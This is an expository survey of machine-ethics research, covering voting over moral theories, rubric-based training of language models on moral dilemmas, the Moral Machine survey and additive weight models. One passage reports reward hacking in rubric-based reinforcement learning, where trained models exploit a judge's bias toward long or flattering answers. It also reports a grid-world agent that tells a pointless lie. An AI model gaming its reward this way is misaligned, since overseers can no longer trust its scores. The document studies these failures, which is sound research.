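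With only one decision to make, neither network had a reason to save votes. Both spent everything, so the theory with the higher credence won whether there were two people on the track or ten. Nash voting also failed to compromise. In another version of the case, the agent could push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing. With five people on the main track, the scores are:

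| Option | Utilitarian reward | Deontological reward |
|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 |
| Divert towards two | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −5 | 0 |

Diverting the trolley scores only one point below the best option under each theory, so it is an attractive compromise when the credences in the theories are close. But apart from minor artefacts, Nash voting never chose it.

Their second method, variance voting, removes the scope for strategy by calculating the votes directly from the scores. The vote for action a on behalf of theory i is:

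Cᵢ × (Qᵢ(a) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Here Cᵢ is the credence in theory i, and Qᵢ(a) is the total score the theory gives to action a and whatever the agent does afterwards. The average score of the available actions is μᵢ, and σᵢ measures how widely the theory's scores for different actions spread, averaged over the situations the agent encounters. Multiplying a theory's scores by ten multiplies both the top and the bottom of the fraction by ten, so the vote stays the same. Variance voting did choose the compromise when the credences were similar, and it favoured the utilitarian option more as the number of people on the track rose.

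Applied to rewards A and B, the formula has the drawback that the car's choice in one kind of crash depends on how often it meets other kinds. If the car only ever meets the case with five people ahead, it swerves whenever p is above 0.5, whatever units the engineer uses for B. If it instead meets two kinds of crash equally often, one with two people ahead and one with eight, it swerves to save the eight when p is above about 0.24, and to save the two only when p is above about 0.87. It makes sense for the larger group to have the lower threshold, but both thresholds depend on the mix of crashes, which determines σ. Two cars with the same rewards and credences could treat an identical crash differently because one drives in a busy city and the other on quiet country roads.

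Ecoffet and Lehman found a related flaw when they added a "doomsday" action that harms a vast number of people. It scored −300 on the utilitarian reward and −10 on the deontological one, so the agent never chose it. Yet adding it often changed the agent's choice from throwing the switch to doing nothing. The new action widened the spread of the utilitarian scores far more than that of the deontological ones, which shrank the utilitarian vote on the other actions. If there were always five people on the track, for example, the agent would need a credence in utilitarianism of about 0.89, up from 0.5, to throw the switch.

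Nash voting did not have this problem, but a result by the economist Kenneth Arrow limits how far anyone can combine the advantages of both methods. Arrow proved that a voting rule without randomness cannot meet three conditions together: no single voter always gets its way, the rule never picks an option that every voter ranks below some other, and adding a losing option does not change the winner. Arrow's proof does not apply to choosing a theory at random, with probabilities equal to the credences. But if a theory with a credence of 0.1% favoured a catastrophe, an agent that chose this way often enough would eventually cause it.

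The designer also has to decide what counts as one theory. Suppose she gives utilitarianism a credence of 0.6 and deontology 0.4, sets the voting budgets equal to the credences, and makes each vote's strength the square root of the budget used for it. Utilitarianism wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If she then splits deontology into two varieties and gives each a credence of 0.2, their combined vote is 0.89 and they win, even though both recommend the same action as before. Ecoffet and Lehman avoided this by giving every theory the same budget and applying the credences afterwards.

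### The lie to the guard

In another of their grid worlds, a guard protects the large man, and the agent has to lie to the guard before it can push him. The lie doesn't affect the utilitarian reward, but the deontological reward includes a small penalty for lying and a much larger one for pushing. It makes sense either to do nothing or to lie and then push, depending on the agent's credence in each theory and the number of people on the track. An agent trained with Q-learning, a standard method, often lied to the guard but then didn't push the man.

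Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that the best possible action will follow it. Ecoffet and Lehman ran it separately for each theory, so "best" meant best according to that theory. The utilitarian estimate for lying therefore included all the lives that pushing the man would save. This produced a large vote for lying, which outweighed the deontological penalty. At the next step, the deontological vote against pushing was much stronger and won, so the agent had told a lie that helped nobody.

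They fixed this by calculating each estimate from the action the agent actually takes next. If the vote to push is going to fail, the utilitarian estimate for lying no longer includes the lives that pushing would have saved. Apart from rare glitches in training, the agent then either did nothing or carried out the whole plan.

One can recognise the useless lie as a mistake without choosing between the theories, because it was worse than doing nothing on one reward and no better on the other. Pushing the man scored better than not pushing him on only one of the rewards, so whether the agent should have pushed him depended on the credence given to each theory. Ecoffet and Lehman assumed these credences would come from the designer's beliefs or from a survey, and hoped that future agents might revise their own credences from experience. Crash records could not help with that revision, at least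 for rewards A and B.

### Learning reasons from correction

Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, objects to putting morality into a reward at all. She argues that giving numbers to the outcomes of actions fits most naturally with consequentialism. She proposes instead an agent that learns reasons and an order of priority among them.

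Her example is a robot that has to carry a package across a narrow bridge. There may be someone on the bridge whom it could knock into the river, and someone already drowning. The robot stores rules that link facts to obligations, such as the rule that if somebody is in the water, it has a reason to rescue them. It starts without this rule and carries on with its delivery while the person drowns. A "moral judge", perhaps a group of people with a stake in the system, then points out that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the robot adds the rule. When two obligations conflict, further corrections teach it which takes priority. Separate components make the robot act on the obligations it derives.

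Such a robot does not need to express drowning and pushing in a common unit. It also stores its reasons as explicit rules, so people can inspect them, and it can apply them wherever the same facts hold. But a ranking does not easily account for the number of people affected. A driverless car that ranked "do not redirect harm" above "save the people ahead" would stay on course whether two people or twelve were ahead, unless it had another rule about large groups. Dargasz herself discusses the approach's neglect of consequences and their probabilities as a problem.

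The corrections in Dargasz's experiments came from a moral judge programmed with fixed rules, so the prototype showed that an agent can learn reasons from correction, but not that the reasons were good. Dargasz says the approach does not presuppose access to an ethical ground truth, but in practice the agent treats the judge's corrections as correct. Her example of arguably sound reasoning is a robot that has learned to rank rescue first and so pushes one person off the bridge to save another from drowning. Many of the philosophers who would not push a man off a footbridge to save five would presumably have taught the robot not to push.

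### Teaching a language model one theory

Language models can state their reasons in words, which makes those reasons easier to reward. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) trained a small model to follow one moral theory at a time. They had a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, reason through 680 dilemmas as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist, and used its choices as labels. During training, the small model earned 3 points for choosing the action Claude had chosen under the theory, lost 1 for choosing the other action, and lost 3 if its decision was unclear. It also earned 0.3 points for each keyword it used that was associated with the theory, up to 2 points.

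An and Du trained the model on 119 dilemmas and tested it on 50 others. They measured how closely its choices matched each theory, with the three scores adding up to 1. Training on utilitarian labels raised the utilitarian score from 0.207 to 0.964, and training on deontological labels raised the deontological score from 0.207 to 0.657. Training on virtue ethics lowered the virtue ethics score, which started at 0.586. The two increased scores are the best from any point in training, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The deontological score peaked halfway through and then fell.

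The utilitarian result is still good evidence that a model can extend a theory's verdicts to dilemmas it has not seen, at least when they come from the same collection. But the small model learned Claude's reading of utilitarianism, which may differ from the theory itself. In one dilemma, a wounded enemy soldier will soon be able to fight again, and the choice labeled utilitarian is to kill him. A utilitarian could easily disagree, since wars might go much worse for everyone if soldiers killed the wounded.

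### Scoring the reasoning

In *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid choosing a moral theory. Their benchmark contains 1,000 moral dilemmas, each with its own rubric, a list of weighted criteria for scoring a written answer. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy, about two-thirds of whom had doctorates, wrote the rubrics, and a second expert reviewed each one. The rubrics contain 23,018 criteria in total, with weights from +3 for something critically important to −3 for something critically harmful.

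One dilemma concerns a research expedition in the Himalayas. The team's strongest climber, Alex, is showing early signs of altitude sickness. Turning back would protect him but lose data that might help doctors treat oxygen deprivation. The rubric has 20 criteria, including these:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Explains that turning back could cost a treatment that saves lives | +3 |
| Considers that Alex's symptoms may signal danger for the others | +3 |
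| Considers the loss of grant funding | +2 |
| States a clear conclusion | +3 |
| Claims that one option is universally correct | −3 |
| Recommends leaving Alex behind with a colleague | −3 |

A judge model is a language model that decides whether another model's answer meets each criterion in the rubric. An answer that meets every positive criterion and no negative ones scores 100. The expedition rubric rewards a clear conclusion, whether that is to climb or to turn back.

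Chiu and colleagues checked this neutrality by having experts write high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets scored almost the same, averaging 0.53 and 0.55. Thirty cases are too few to rule out a modest bias, but a large one would probably have shown up. The rubrics also distinguished good arguments from deliberately poor ones the experts wrote for comparison.

However, the rubrics are not entirely neutral. Under the expedition rubric, a response loses marks for calling one option universally correct, which a convinced Kantian might do after careful thought. The instructions also allowed experts to require a particular answer, more often when the AI system itself had to act than when it was giving advice.

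A rubric for the driverless car might give 3 points for noticing that swerving would save four more people, and 3 for noticing that the person at the side was in no danger until the car turned. An answer could meet both criteria whether it recommended swerving or staying on course. Training on such a rubric could teach a model to discuss the crash well, but it would not determine what the car should do, and a car with failed brakes must either swerve or stay. If the experts add a criterion that rewards swerving, the model gets feedback on the choice, but that feedback is only the experts' verdict.

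### Training on the rubrics

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, turned the benchmark into a training signal. Their reward for an answer is:

r = (weight of the positive criteria it meets ÷ total positive weight) − (weight of the negative criteria it meets ÷ total negative weight)

The second fraction ignores the minus signs, so r runs from −1 to 1. In the expedition case, the positive weights add up to 45 and the negative ones to 6. An answer that meets positive criteria worth 36 but also calls one option universally correct scores 36/45 − 3/6, or 0.3. Without that claim it would score 0.8, a difference of a quarter of the range. *MoReBench* instead divides by the total of all the weights, so the same claim would lower the score by about 6% of the range. The size of the penalty therefore depends on the engineers' choice of formula as well as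 the experts' choice of weights.

Training needs a judge model to score a huge number of answers, and using GPT-5 would have been too expensive. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a much smaller model to imitate GPT-5's scoring. It agreed with GPT-5 on 87% of judgments for the main dilemmas and 69% for a separate set that asks for reasoning within a given moral theory. GPT-5 agreed with human experts more than the other judge models Chiu and colleagues tested, but its agreement score was only about 77 out of 100.

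They called this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but a judge model does not apply exact rules as Lean does. Deciding whether an answer "weighs at least two competing value propositions" requires interpretation, even when the criterion is fairly clear.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, using DAPO, a method that pushes a model towards its highest-scoring answers. Its score rose from 0.37 to 0.67 on the main dilemmas and from 0.45 to 0.76 on the dilemmas about particular theories. The 0.76 score is less trustworthy because the small judge agreed with GPT-5 least often on those dilemmas.

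The researchers had expected a different method, FlowRL, to work better. FlowRL trains a model to keep producing varied answers, in proportion to how well each scores, which seemed to suit dilemmas with several defensible solutions. It reached only 0.60 on the main dilemmas. To find out why, they collected 500 high-scoring answers to each of several mathematical problems and moral dilemmas, and mapped them so that answers with similar meanings lay close together. In the six cases they show, the mathematical answers formed several clusters, while the moral answers mostly gathered in one.

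Sample answers to another dilemma were also alike. In this one, a brand has given a fashion blogger a substandard dress and offers career opportunities in return for a positive review. Zhang and colleagues print six answers from models trained in three different ways. All six list the pros and cons of each option, then recommend writing an honest but constructive review and talking to the brand privately.

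### Two readings of the higher scores

Zhang and colleagues lean towards the view that engineers can train moral reasoning much as they train mathematics. They suggest that good moral answers cluster because only a limited range of approaches is ethically appropriate. If so, a method that seeks the highest scores would work well. This view has some merit, since the rubrics do distinguish careful arguments from careless ones, and philosophy students also improve by having their essays marked. A model that learned to notice whom a decision affects would have learned something useful, even if nobody could verify its conclusions.

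The model may instead have learned what the rubrics reward, which would explain the clustering at least as well. A correct answer to a mathematical problem can take any route, but an answer about the expedition gets full marks only if it mentions the grant funding, the risk to the other climbers and 16 other specified points. Answers that satisfy the same long list are bound to resemble each other, whether or not moral reasoning has only one good form. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that other rewards might give different results.

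Testing the trained models on new dilemmas, with rubrics by different experts and a different judge model, would distinguish the readings most clearly. Zhang and colleagues do not describe a separate set of test dilemmas for the trained models, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with particular rubrics. Longer answers may also account for some of the gain. Chiu and colleagues found that longer answers have more opportunities to meet criteria, and offered a second score that corrects for this, but the training reward does not.

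Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, asked models to write rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas instead of answering them. A Qwen model of the same generation and size as the one in the training study covered 83% of the content of the human rubrics, although its ordinary answers scored only 58%. It evidently could produce most of the relevant considerations but left many of them out of its answers. Training on rubrics could therefore raise a model's score considerably by teaching it to write down more of what it can already identify. That may improve its advice, but it is different from learning to reason.

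They also found that 44% of the human rubrics broke the benchmark's own rule that criteria should fit most good answers, not just one line of argument. Rewriting those rubrics to follow the rule raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points, with no change to the answers. A model trained on the original rubrics would have learned the arguments their writers preferred along with what makes an argument good.

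Similar problems occur outside ethics. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge model's score as the sum of the answer's true quality, the judge's biases and random noise. Training can raise the score by exploiting the biases, such as a bias toward long or flattering answers. Using a better judge does not fully solve the problem. In experiments described in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trained model beat its untrained version when strong judge models used the rubric, but lost when similar judges compared the answers without it. The rubric had left out things that mattered, such as factual precision and conciseness. In ethics, even defining the true quality that the rubric should measure is harder.

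A later study, *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026), tested whether rewarding good moral arguments improves judgment on new cases. A small Gemma model wrote eight competing arguments about each of 156 dilemmas from classic novels. It then compared its own arguments in pairs for logic, rhetoric and how well they dealt with opposing views, and the winners earned a higher reward. The model was a reasonable judge. On a separate set of arguments that people had already rated, it picked the one they preferred in 78.5% of the pairs where it gave a consistent answer.

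After training, the model was more decisive. On ambiguous dilemmas, swapping the order of the two options changed its verdict 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%. Its moral judgment did not improve on the study's other measures. When people described the same conflict from each side, the model sided with the narrator both times about as often as before, in 44.0% of cases compared with 45.3%. It accepted a user's framing slightly more often. On a test that asks for the moral of a fable, its accuracy fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. Of the style features the researchers measured, the reward most favoured words such as "must" and "should".

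These results come from one small model, which was rewarded for general argument quality, not for meeting a detailed expert rubric. Naming the moral of a fable is also rather different from deciding whom to save. Even so, the results count against assuming that a model which argues better will judge better. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, found a related mismatch: some larger models justified their choices with more sophisticated principles than the choices reflected. Until someone runs similar tests on models trained with expert rubrics, the second reading seems safer.

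## What people's answers can and cannot supply

A rubric can reward a careful discussion of a trolley case without settling what the driverless car should do. Researchers who want a verdict usually put the case to a group of people and treat their answers as the ground truth. Suppose 800 out of 1,000 respondents think the car should swerve into one person to avoid hitting five. The case then gets the label "swerve", and a system can learn from it as it would from a photograph labelled "cat".

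Nobody can check the label on a trolley case the way they can check a photograph labeled "cat" by looking for the cat, so training depends heavily on the quality of people's answers. Answers are a poor training target if people would give different ones when the question was reworded or the danger was real, and even consistent answers might be wrong.

### The Moral Machine

The largest collection of answers comes from the Moral Machine, an MIT website about driverless car crashes that opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Other researchers have since fitted weights to these decisions, combined them by voting and used them as a benchmark.

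Each screen shows two pictures of a driverless car whose brakes have failed. In one, the car stays on course and kills one group, and in the other it swerves and kills a different group. The respondent clicks on the outcome she prefers. Each group has one to five members, drawn from 20 characters that include a baby in a pushchair, a pregnant woman, a male executive, a homeless person, a criminal and a cat. The scenarios leave out non-fatal injuries and recognition errors, such as the car classifying a child as an adult.

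A session has 13 screens. Two screens test each of six attributes: species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. An age screen, for instance, has younger characters on one side and the same number of older ones on the other. The thirteenth screen is random. The program also varies which group dies if the car stays on course, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. The researchers needed so many respondents because there are about 26 million possible screens.

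Awad and colleagues measured each preference by how much more often respondents spared one kind of character than the other, averaged over everything else on the screen. The probability of being spared was 0.49 higher for the young than for the old. Since the young always faced the old on the screens that tested age, the young must have been spared about 74.5% of the time and the old 25.5%. Respondents had stronger preferences for humans over pets and for more lives over fewer. They moderately preferred to spare people who were crossing legally, and they favoured executives over homeless people. Their preferences for fit people, women and pedestrians were weaker.

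The weakest preference was for staying on course, at 0.06, or a split of about 53 to 47. This attribute is the closest to the penalty for redirecting harm onto someone, which is what separates reward A from reward B. An engineer who set the penalty from these answers would probably make it small.

However, some of the difference in size comes from the design. On gender screens, women always faced men, so respondents never chose between two groups of men. Awad and colleagues expect that adding screens with similar groups on both sides, and giving those screens equal weight, would halve the effects of species, age, gender, fitness and status, and increase the effects of staying on course, crossing legally and being a pedestrian. The directions would stay the same, but an engineer who wants to trade one preference off against another also needs the sizes.

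### Who answered, and where

About 2.3 million people took part in the Moral Machine experiment. About 70% were men, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match the US population by age, gender, income and education, and only the preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers changed much. The method assumes that 70-year-old women who visit a website about self-driving car crashes think like other women their age, which may be false.

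Almost half a million respondents also gave details about themselves. Men and women, rich and poor, and religious and non-religious respondents leaned the same way on all nine attributes, though to different degrees. For example, both sexes preferred to spare women, but women did so more strongly.

Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their preferences were, and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some countries with French influence. The preferences for sparing the young and for sparing people of high status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Southern respondents also strongly favoured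 sparing women and fit people, and cared less than the others about sparing humans over pets.

Most people in a country with a weaker preference for the young may still choose to save one child over one old man, but they could easily choose two old men over one child, when saving the young competes with saving more lives. A manufacturer that sells the same car in Japan and Colombia would then have conflicting labels for the same crash.

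### Stable averages

The site showed its screens in random order, so Awad and colleagues could check whether earlier screens influenced later answers. They estimated each preference separately for each screen position, from first to thirteenth, and found very similar results. Whether an outcome appeared on the left or the right also made little difference. Respondents who opened a written description of the scene had stronger preferences than those who relied on the pictures, possibly because some of the others had not recognised the characters.

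These are good results, but they concern averages, which can stay the same while many people change their minds if the changes cancel out. With 26 million possible screens, hardly anyone saw the same one twice, so the data cannot show whether individuals would repeat their answers.

The data also cannot show how long the preferences will last. The earliest answers are now ten years old. Awad and colleagues describe the preferences as a baseline from before driverless cars had faced such choices on the road. They thought opinion might well change once cars began to kill identifiable people.

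### When the harm is real

Clicking on a picture hurts nobody, so *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) used a trolley case with live mice to test what people do when they think their choice matters. One at a time, 192 students entered a laboratory where an electroshock machine was connected to two cages, one with five mice and the other with one. An experimenter told each student that the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. The machine never delivered a shock, as the students learned afterwards. Another 83 students only read about the situation and said what they would do.

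Thirty-four percent of the students who read about the choice said they would let the shock go to the five mice, but only 16% of those who faced it in the laboratory did so. All the students had rated actions in ten imaginary dilemmas. Those ratings helped to predict answers to the written mouse case, but Bostyn and colleagues found no significant link between them and what students did in the laboratory. But students who were more willing to sacrifice one for many in the imaginary dilemmas had fewer doubts about their real decision and felt less uncomfortable.

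The lack of a link between the laboratory students' ratings and their choices is weaker evidence than it may seem. These students had rated the dilemmas one or two weeks earlier, while the others went straight from the ratings to the written mouse case. The laboratory students were also, on average, 55% sure that no shock would come. Most of them still felt very uncomfortable, and the results held when the researchers left out those who were certain it was a trick. Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, pointed out that earlier experiments had already compared real and imagined trolley cases, and that this one had replaced the victims with mice and the harm with electric shocks.

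*Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025) describes a larger test with human victims. Its 794 participants chose whether to let two people receive painful electric shocks or to shock a third person instead. The shocks were real, and the people at risk were working with the researchers. This time, answers to ordinary hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted what participants chose, so the claim that such answers have nothing to do with conduct looks too strong.

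The participants faced the same choice twice, and about a third of them chose differently the second time. Most of those who changed wanted to share the pain more fairly, since someone had already suffered in the first round. That is a good reason, but it creates a problem for anyone collecting labels, because the usual description of a trolley case leaves out what happened beforehand, which determined these people's answers.

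Real and imagined choices differ for several possible reasons. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* (2014) raises the possibility that bizarre scenarios prompt people to think in ways they normally wouldn't. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that people may also answer imaginary cases partly to look good. They cite an earlier experiment, *What we say and what we do* (2012), in which people were more willing to hurt someone for money when they believed the harm was real than when they answered on paper. Participants in the experiment with the mice were also readier to inflict harm they believed was real, but they did it to spare four more animals.

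Most students chose to redirect the shock whether the mice were real (84%) or imaginary (66%), so an engineer who trains a machine on majority verdicts would get the same label either way. But an 18-point shift could change the label in the footbridge case, where about half of respondents worldwide would push the man. It is also unclear whether the engineer should prefer the real choices. A person with 20 seconds to act may panic, and her view of what a car should do, formed with time to think, could well be the better guide.

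### A third option

The Moral Machine forces respondents to pick one group or the other, with no option for people who want a car to ignore sex, age and wealth. Bigman and Gray argue in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020) that this is why the results show preferences for women, the young and the rich.

Bigman and Gray asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how driverless cars should choose. They randomly assigned each person to one of two versions of the questions.

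One version made respondents choose which group the car should kill, as the Moral Machine does. The other added the option of treating both groups equally. Each question was about one attribute.

When respondents had only two options, 87.7% chose to save women over men. When they could also choose to treat men and women equally, 97.9% did so. About 80% wanted equal treatment for children and elderly people. Equal treatment was the most popular answer for every attribute except the number of people.

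The two gender results can be reconciled. Someone may have a slight preference for saving women that she would use to break a tie but would never want a manufacturer to build into a car. If most people are like her, a forced choice will produce a large majority for saving women. The size of a majority shows how many people share a preference, but not how strongly they hold it.

In their reply, the Moral Machine researchers pointed out that the wording had changed as well as the number of options. The first two options mentioned killing, while the third spoke only of treating lives equally. They suggested that wording the third as "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would be just as accurate and much less popular. Bigman and Gray had tested a more neutral wording with another 843 Americans, saying that the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal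 features. Support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions, but it remained very high for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). On legality, 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

The Moral Machine researchers also argued that their respondents could have ignored age by choosing on some other basis, such as whether the car had to swerve. If millions had done so, the effect of age would have disappeared. The researchers had further evidence from a page that users saw after judging the crashes. It showed a slider for each attribute, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment, and 585,531 users moved at least one slider. Each slider started at an estimate based on the user's choices, which may have influenced where it ended up, but the pattern was similar among those who moved it.

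| Attribute | Two-option screens | Sliders | Three options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | More lives, strongly | More lives | More lives |
| Age | The young, strongly | The young | Equal treatment |
| Legality | The law-abiding, moderately | The law-abiding | Depends on the wording |
| Status | High status | Equal treatment | Equal treatment |
| Fitness | The fit, weakly | Equal treatment | Equal treatment |
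| Gender | Women, weakly | Equal treatment | Equal treatment |

The preference for saving more lives is the only one in the table that all three methods support, so it is the best candidate for a stable label. Age remains disputed. On status, users' slider settings contradicted their own choices, and the researchers accepted that the screens had probably recorded a bias that users would not want anyone to act on.

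Equal treatment is a sensible policy, but it does not determine which choice to label correct. If the brakes fail and the car must kill either a child or an old man, a car that ignores age still needs some other basis for its choice, such as staying in its lane. Bigman and Gray asked another 993 Americans to choose between a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people and whether it had to swerve, and one that also considered age, gender and status. Of these respondents, 89.9% chose the first car.

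### Approving of a car and buying it

Answers also depend on whether people are thinking as moral judges, customers or voters. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys of Americans, with 182 to 451 participants each. In the first, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved, and in the second survey only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one.

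The third survey asked participants to imagine riding with another person, in some cases a family member. Even with a relative in the car, they rated sacrificing the passengers to save more people as moral on average. They then rated how likely they were to buy two kinds of car on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that protected its passengers at all costs and 19 for one that would sacrifice them.

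Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. People would like others to drive cars that minimise deaths, but are tempted to buy one that protects its owner. These preferences are consistent, just as someone can think that everybody should pay a tax and still be reluctant to pay it alone.

The usual remedy is a law that binds everyone, but participants did not want that either. Their average support for legally requiring the sacrifice was below the midpoint of the scale, even when it would save ten people. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such a law and 21 with one. Bonnefon and colleagues therefore warn that the law could lead to more deaths overall if it put people off a safer technology. They based this on stated intentions at a time when hardly anyone could buy such a car, and they cautioned that the gap might not last.

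So an engineer who wants a label for this crash could get "sacrifice the passenger" by asking what is moral, and "protect the passenger" by asking what people would buy. Surveying more people would make both answers more precise, but it would not help her decide which question to ask.

### Whether a majority can be wrong

Even if a perfect survey removed all these difficulties and showed that 80% of people everywhere calmly and consistently wanted the car to swerve, we could still ask whether they were right. Majorities have approved of slavery, and a well-run poll would not have justified it.

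The bioethicist John Harris made this objection in 2020. He described the reasoning behind the Moral Machine as a series of steps: find out what the public prefers, announce that the public accepts it, treat this acceptance as moral permission, and program cars to spare or kill people accordingly. Harris rejected every step. The move from acceptance to permission seems the most doubtful, because a pedestrian does not obviously lose the claim not to be killed when other people vote against it.

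In 2021, Hubert Etienne opposed using the survey's results as norms for cars, and also the broader idea of computing an ethical decision by combining individual preferences. If that idea is mistaken, a larger or more representative sample will not help, because it would only give a more accurate estimate of people's combined preferences.

The survey's own results partly support these objections. Awad and colleagues found that respondents in more economically unequal countries favoured high-status characters more. Living among large inequalities may well explain why people value an executive above a homeless person, but it gives no reason to think that the executive's life matters more. Bigman and Gray imagine that the site had also made people choose between black and white characters. The answers might have revealed racial bias, but nobody would conclude that people want racist cars, let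 alone that they ought to have them.

Philosophers also rely on what people say about cases. Thomson, for example, built her theory around the verdict that the surgeon must not operate. But a philosopher can reject a verdict when she finds a good argument against it, as Thomson later did with her own view of the bystander. When a system is trained to match survey answers, any departure from them counts as an error, even if it is an improvement.

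Awad and colleagues set out to describe public opinion, which is a strong defence of their survey. They write that policymakers need not follow public opinion on age, gender or status, and that their sample should not be the final word even on what the public wants. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had already ruled in 2017 that cars must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues do not claim that the survey refutes this rule, but they say a government that adopts it will have to explain it and should expect an outcry when a car kills a child to spare an adult.

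Public opinion also matters for reasons unrelated to moral expertise. Driverless cars can save lives only if people buy them and tolerate them on public roads. Even if ethicists agreed on a perfect rule, it would do little good if the public hated it and kept driving ordinary cars. People whom driverless cars put at risk can also reasonably expect a say in how the cars behave.

This defence justifies running the survey, and it gives engineers a prediction they can check, since sales and protests will show whether the public accepts a certain kind of car. But anyone predicting acceptance should ask about buying and regulation as well as about right and wrong, because Bonnefon and colleagues found that people answer these questions differently. They should also ask people who would never visit the Moral Machine.

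The defence does not cover the end of the paper, where Awad and colleagues hope that communities will decide what they believe to be right and make sure that machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences". That goes well beyond describing opinion, and Harris and Etienne are right to resist it. A survey label can accurately record that most respondents wanted the car to swerve. An engineer who treats that label as the correct answer also assumes that the majority is right, and collecting more responses cannot test that assumption.

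## Giving each person a number

A survey label covers only the crash that respondents saw, and a real crash might not match any of the Moral Machine's screens. An engineer who wants a car to follow people's answers therefore needs a way to extend those answers to new cases. Researchers most often give each kind of person a weight, a number for how much saving them counts. An additive model then values each group by adding up its members' weights.

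### Fitting the weights

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, fitted an additive model to 12,478,340 Moral Machine decisions. They kept only the screens on which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Each side has a value, v, which is the sum of its members' weights. The chance that a respondent saves the left side is then:

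P(save left) = exp(v_left) / (exp(v_left) + exp(v_right))

Here exp(v) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power v. If both sides have the same value, the chance is 50%. It approaches 100% as the left side's value rises further above the right side's.

Suppose two people on the left have a weight of 0.7 each, and one person on the right has a weight of 1.0. The total weight is 1.4 on the left and 1.0 on the right. Since exp(1.4) is about 4.06 and exp(1.0) is about 2.72, the chance of saving the pair is 4.06 / (4.06 + 2.72), or about 60%.

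Respondents never state these weights. A computer starts with arbitrary weights, predicts the recorded choices and adjusts them to reduce its errors. If respondents save boys more often than it predicted, for example, it raises the boy's weight. Statisticians call this method logistic regression.

A purely additive model can't represent a reluctance to redirect harm, so Agrawal and colleagues also tried a version with two moral principles. One subtracts a penalty from a side's value if the car has to swerve to save it, and the other subtracts a penalty if the people on that side are crossing illegally. In the invented case, a swerving penalty of 0.6 would reduce the pair's value to 0.8 and their chance of being saved to 45%. This penalty works like the one in reward B, but it comes from people's answers instead of an engineer's choice.

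They fitted each model on 80% of the decisions and tested it on the other 20%. For comparison, they trained a neural network, which could combine the same information in any way that improved its predictions.

| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Every character has the same weight, pets included | 57.1% |
| One weight for all humans, another for all animals | 63.0% |
| A separate weight for each character | 73.2% |
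| Separate weights and the two principles | 76.3% |
| Neural network | 77.4% |

The first model does badly partly because it does no better than chance when the two groups are the same size, as they are on most screens that test age, gender or fitness. Separate weights help a lot. Although the network is more flexible, it beats the model with two principles by only about one percentage point.

No model could do much better than 77% accuracy, because respondents disagree. When they split 60 to 40 on a dilemma, the best possible prediction is wrong for 40% of them. In a follow-up on 15.2 million decisions, *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019), the same three researchers calculated how often they would be right if they always predicted the majority's answer to each dilemma. The result was 80.4%, which is slightly too high because they scored the predictions on the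 same decisions that determined the majorities.

Some of the data are also unreliable. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 answers were to kill four people to spare a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11% and 26% of answers were to kill the humans.

Newer methods have hardly changed the accuracy. Goel, Das and Chopra (2026), in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on a different selection of Moral Machine answers. It predicted 77.1% of the choices held out from training, and a larger version predicted 77.5%. They then extracted one weight per character from the network and added up the weights on each side. The totals agreed with the network's choice in 92% of test cases, compared with 78% for always picking the same side. This suggests the network had mostly learned something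 close to addition, although it could have learned a more complex rule.

### Where adding fails

The additive model makes larger errors on some dilemmas than on others. In one dilemma, a car is heading for a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally, and it can swerve into a cat that is crossing legally. Of the respondents who saw it, 78% chose to save the woman. The model with two principles predicted 41%, because its combined penalties for crossing illegally and for swerving outweighed the difference between the values it assigned to the woman and the cat. The neural network predicted 80%.

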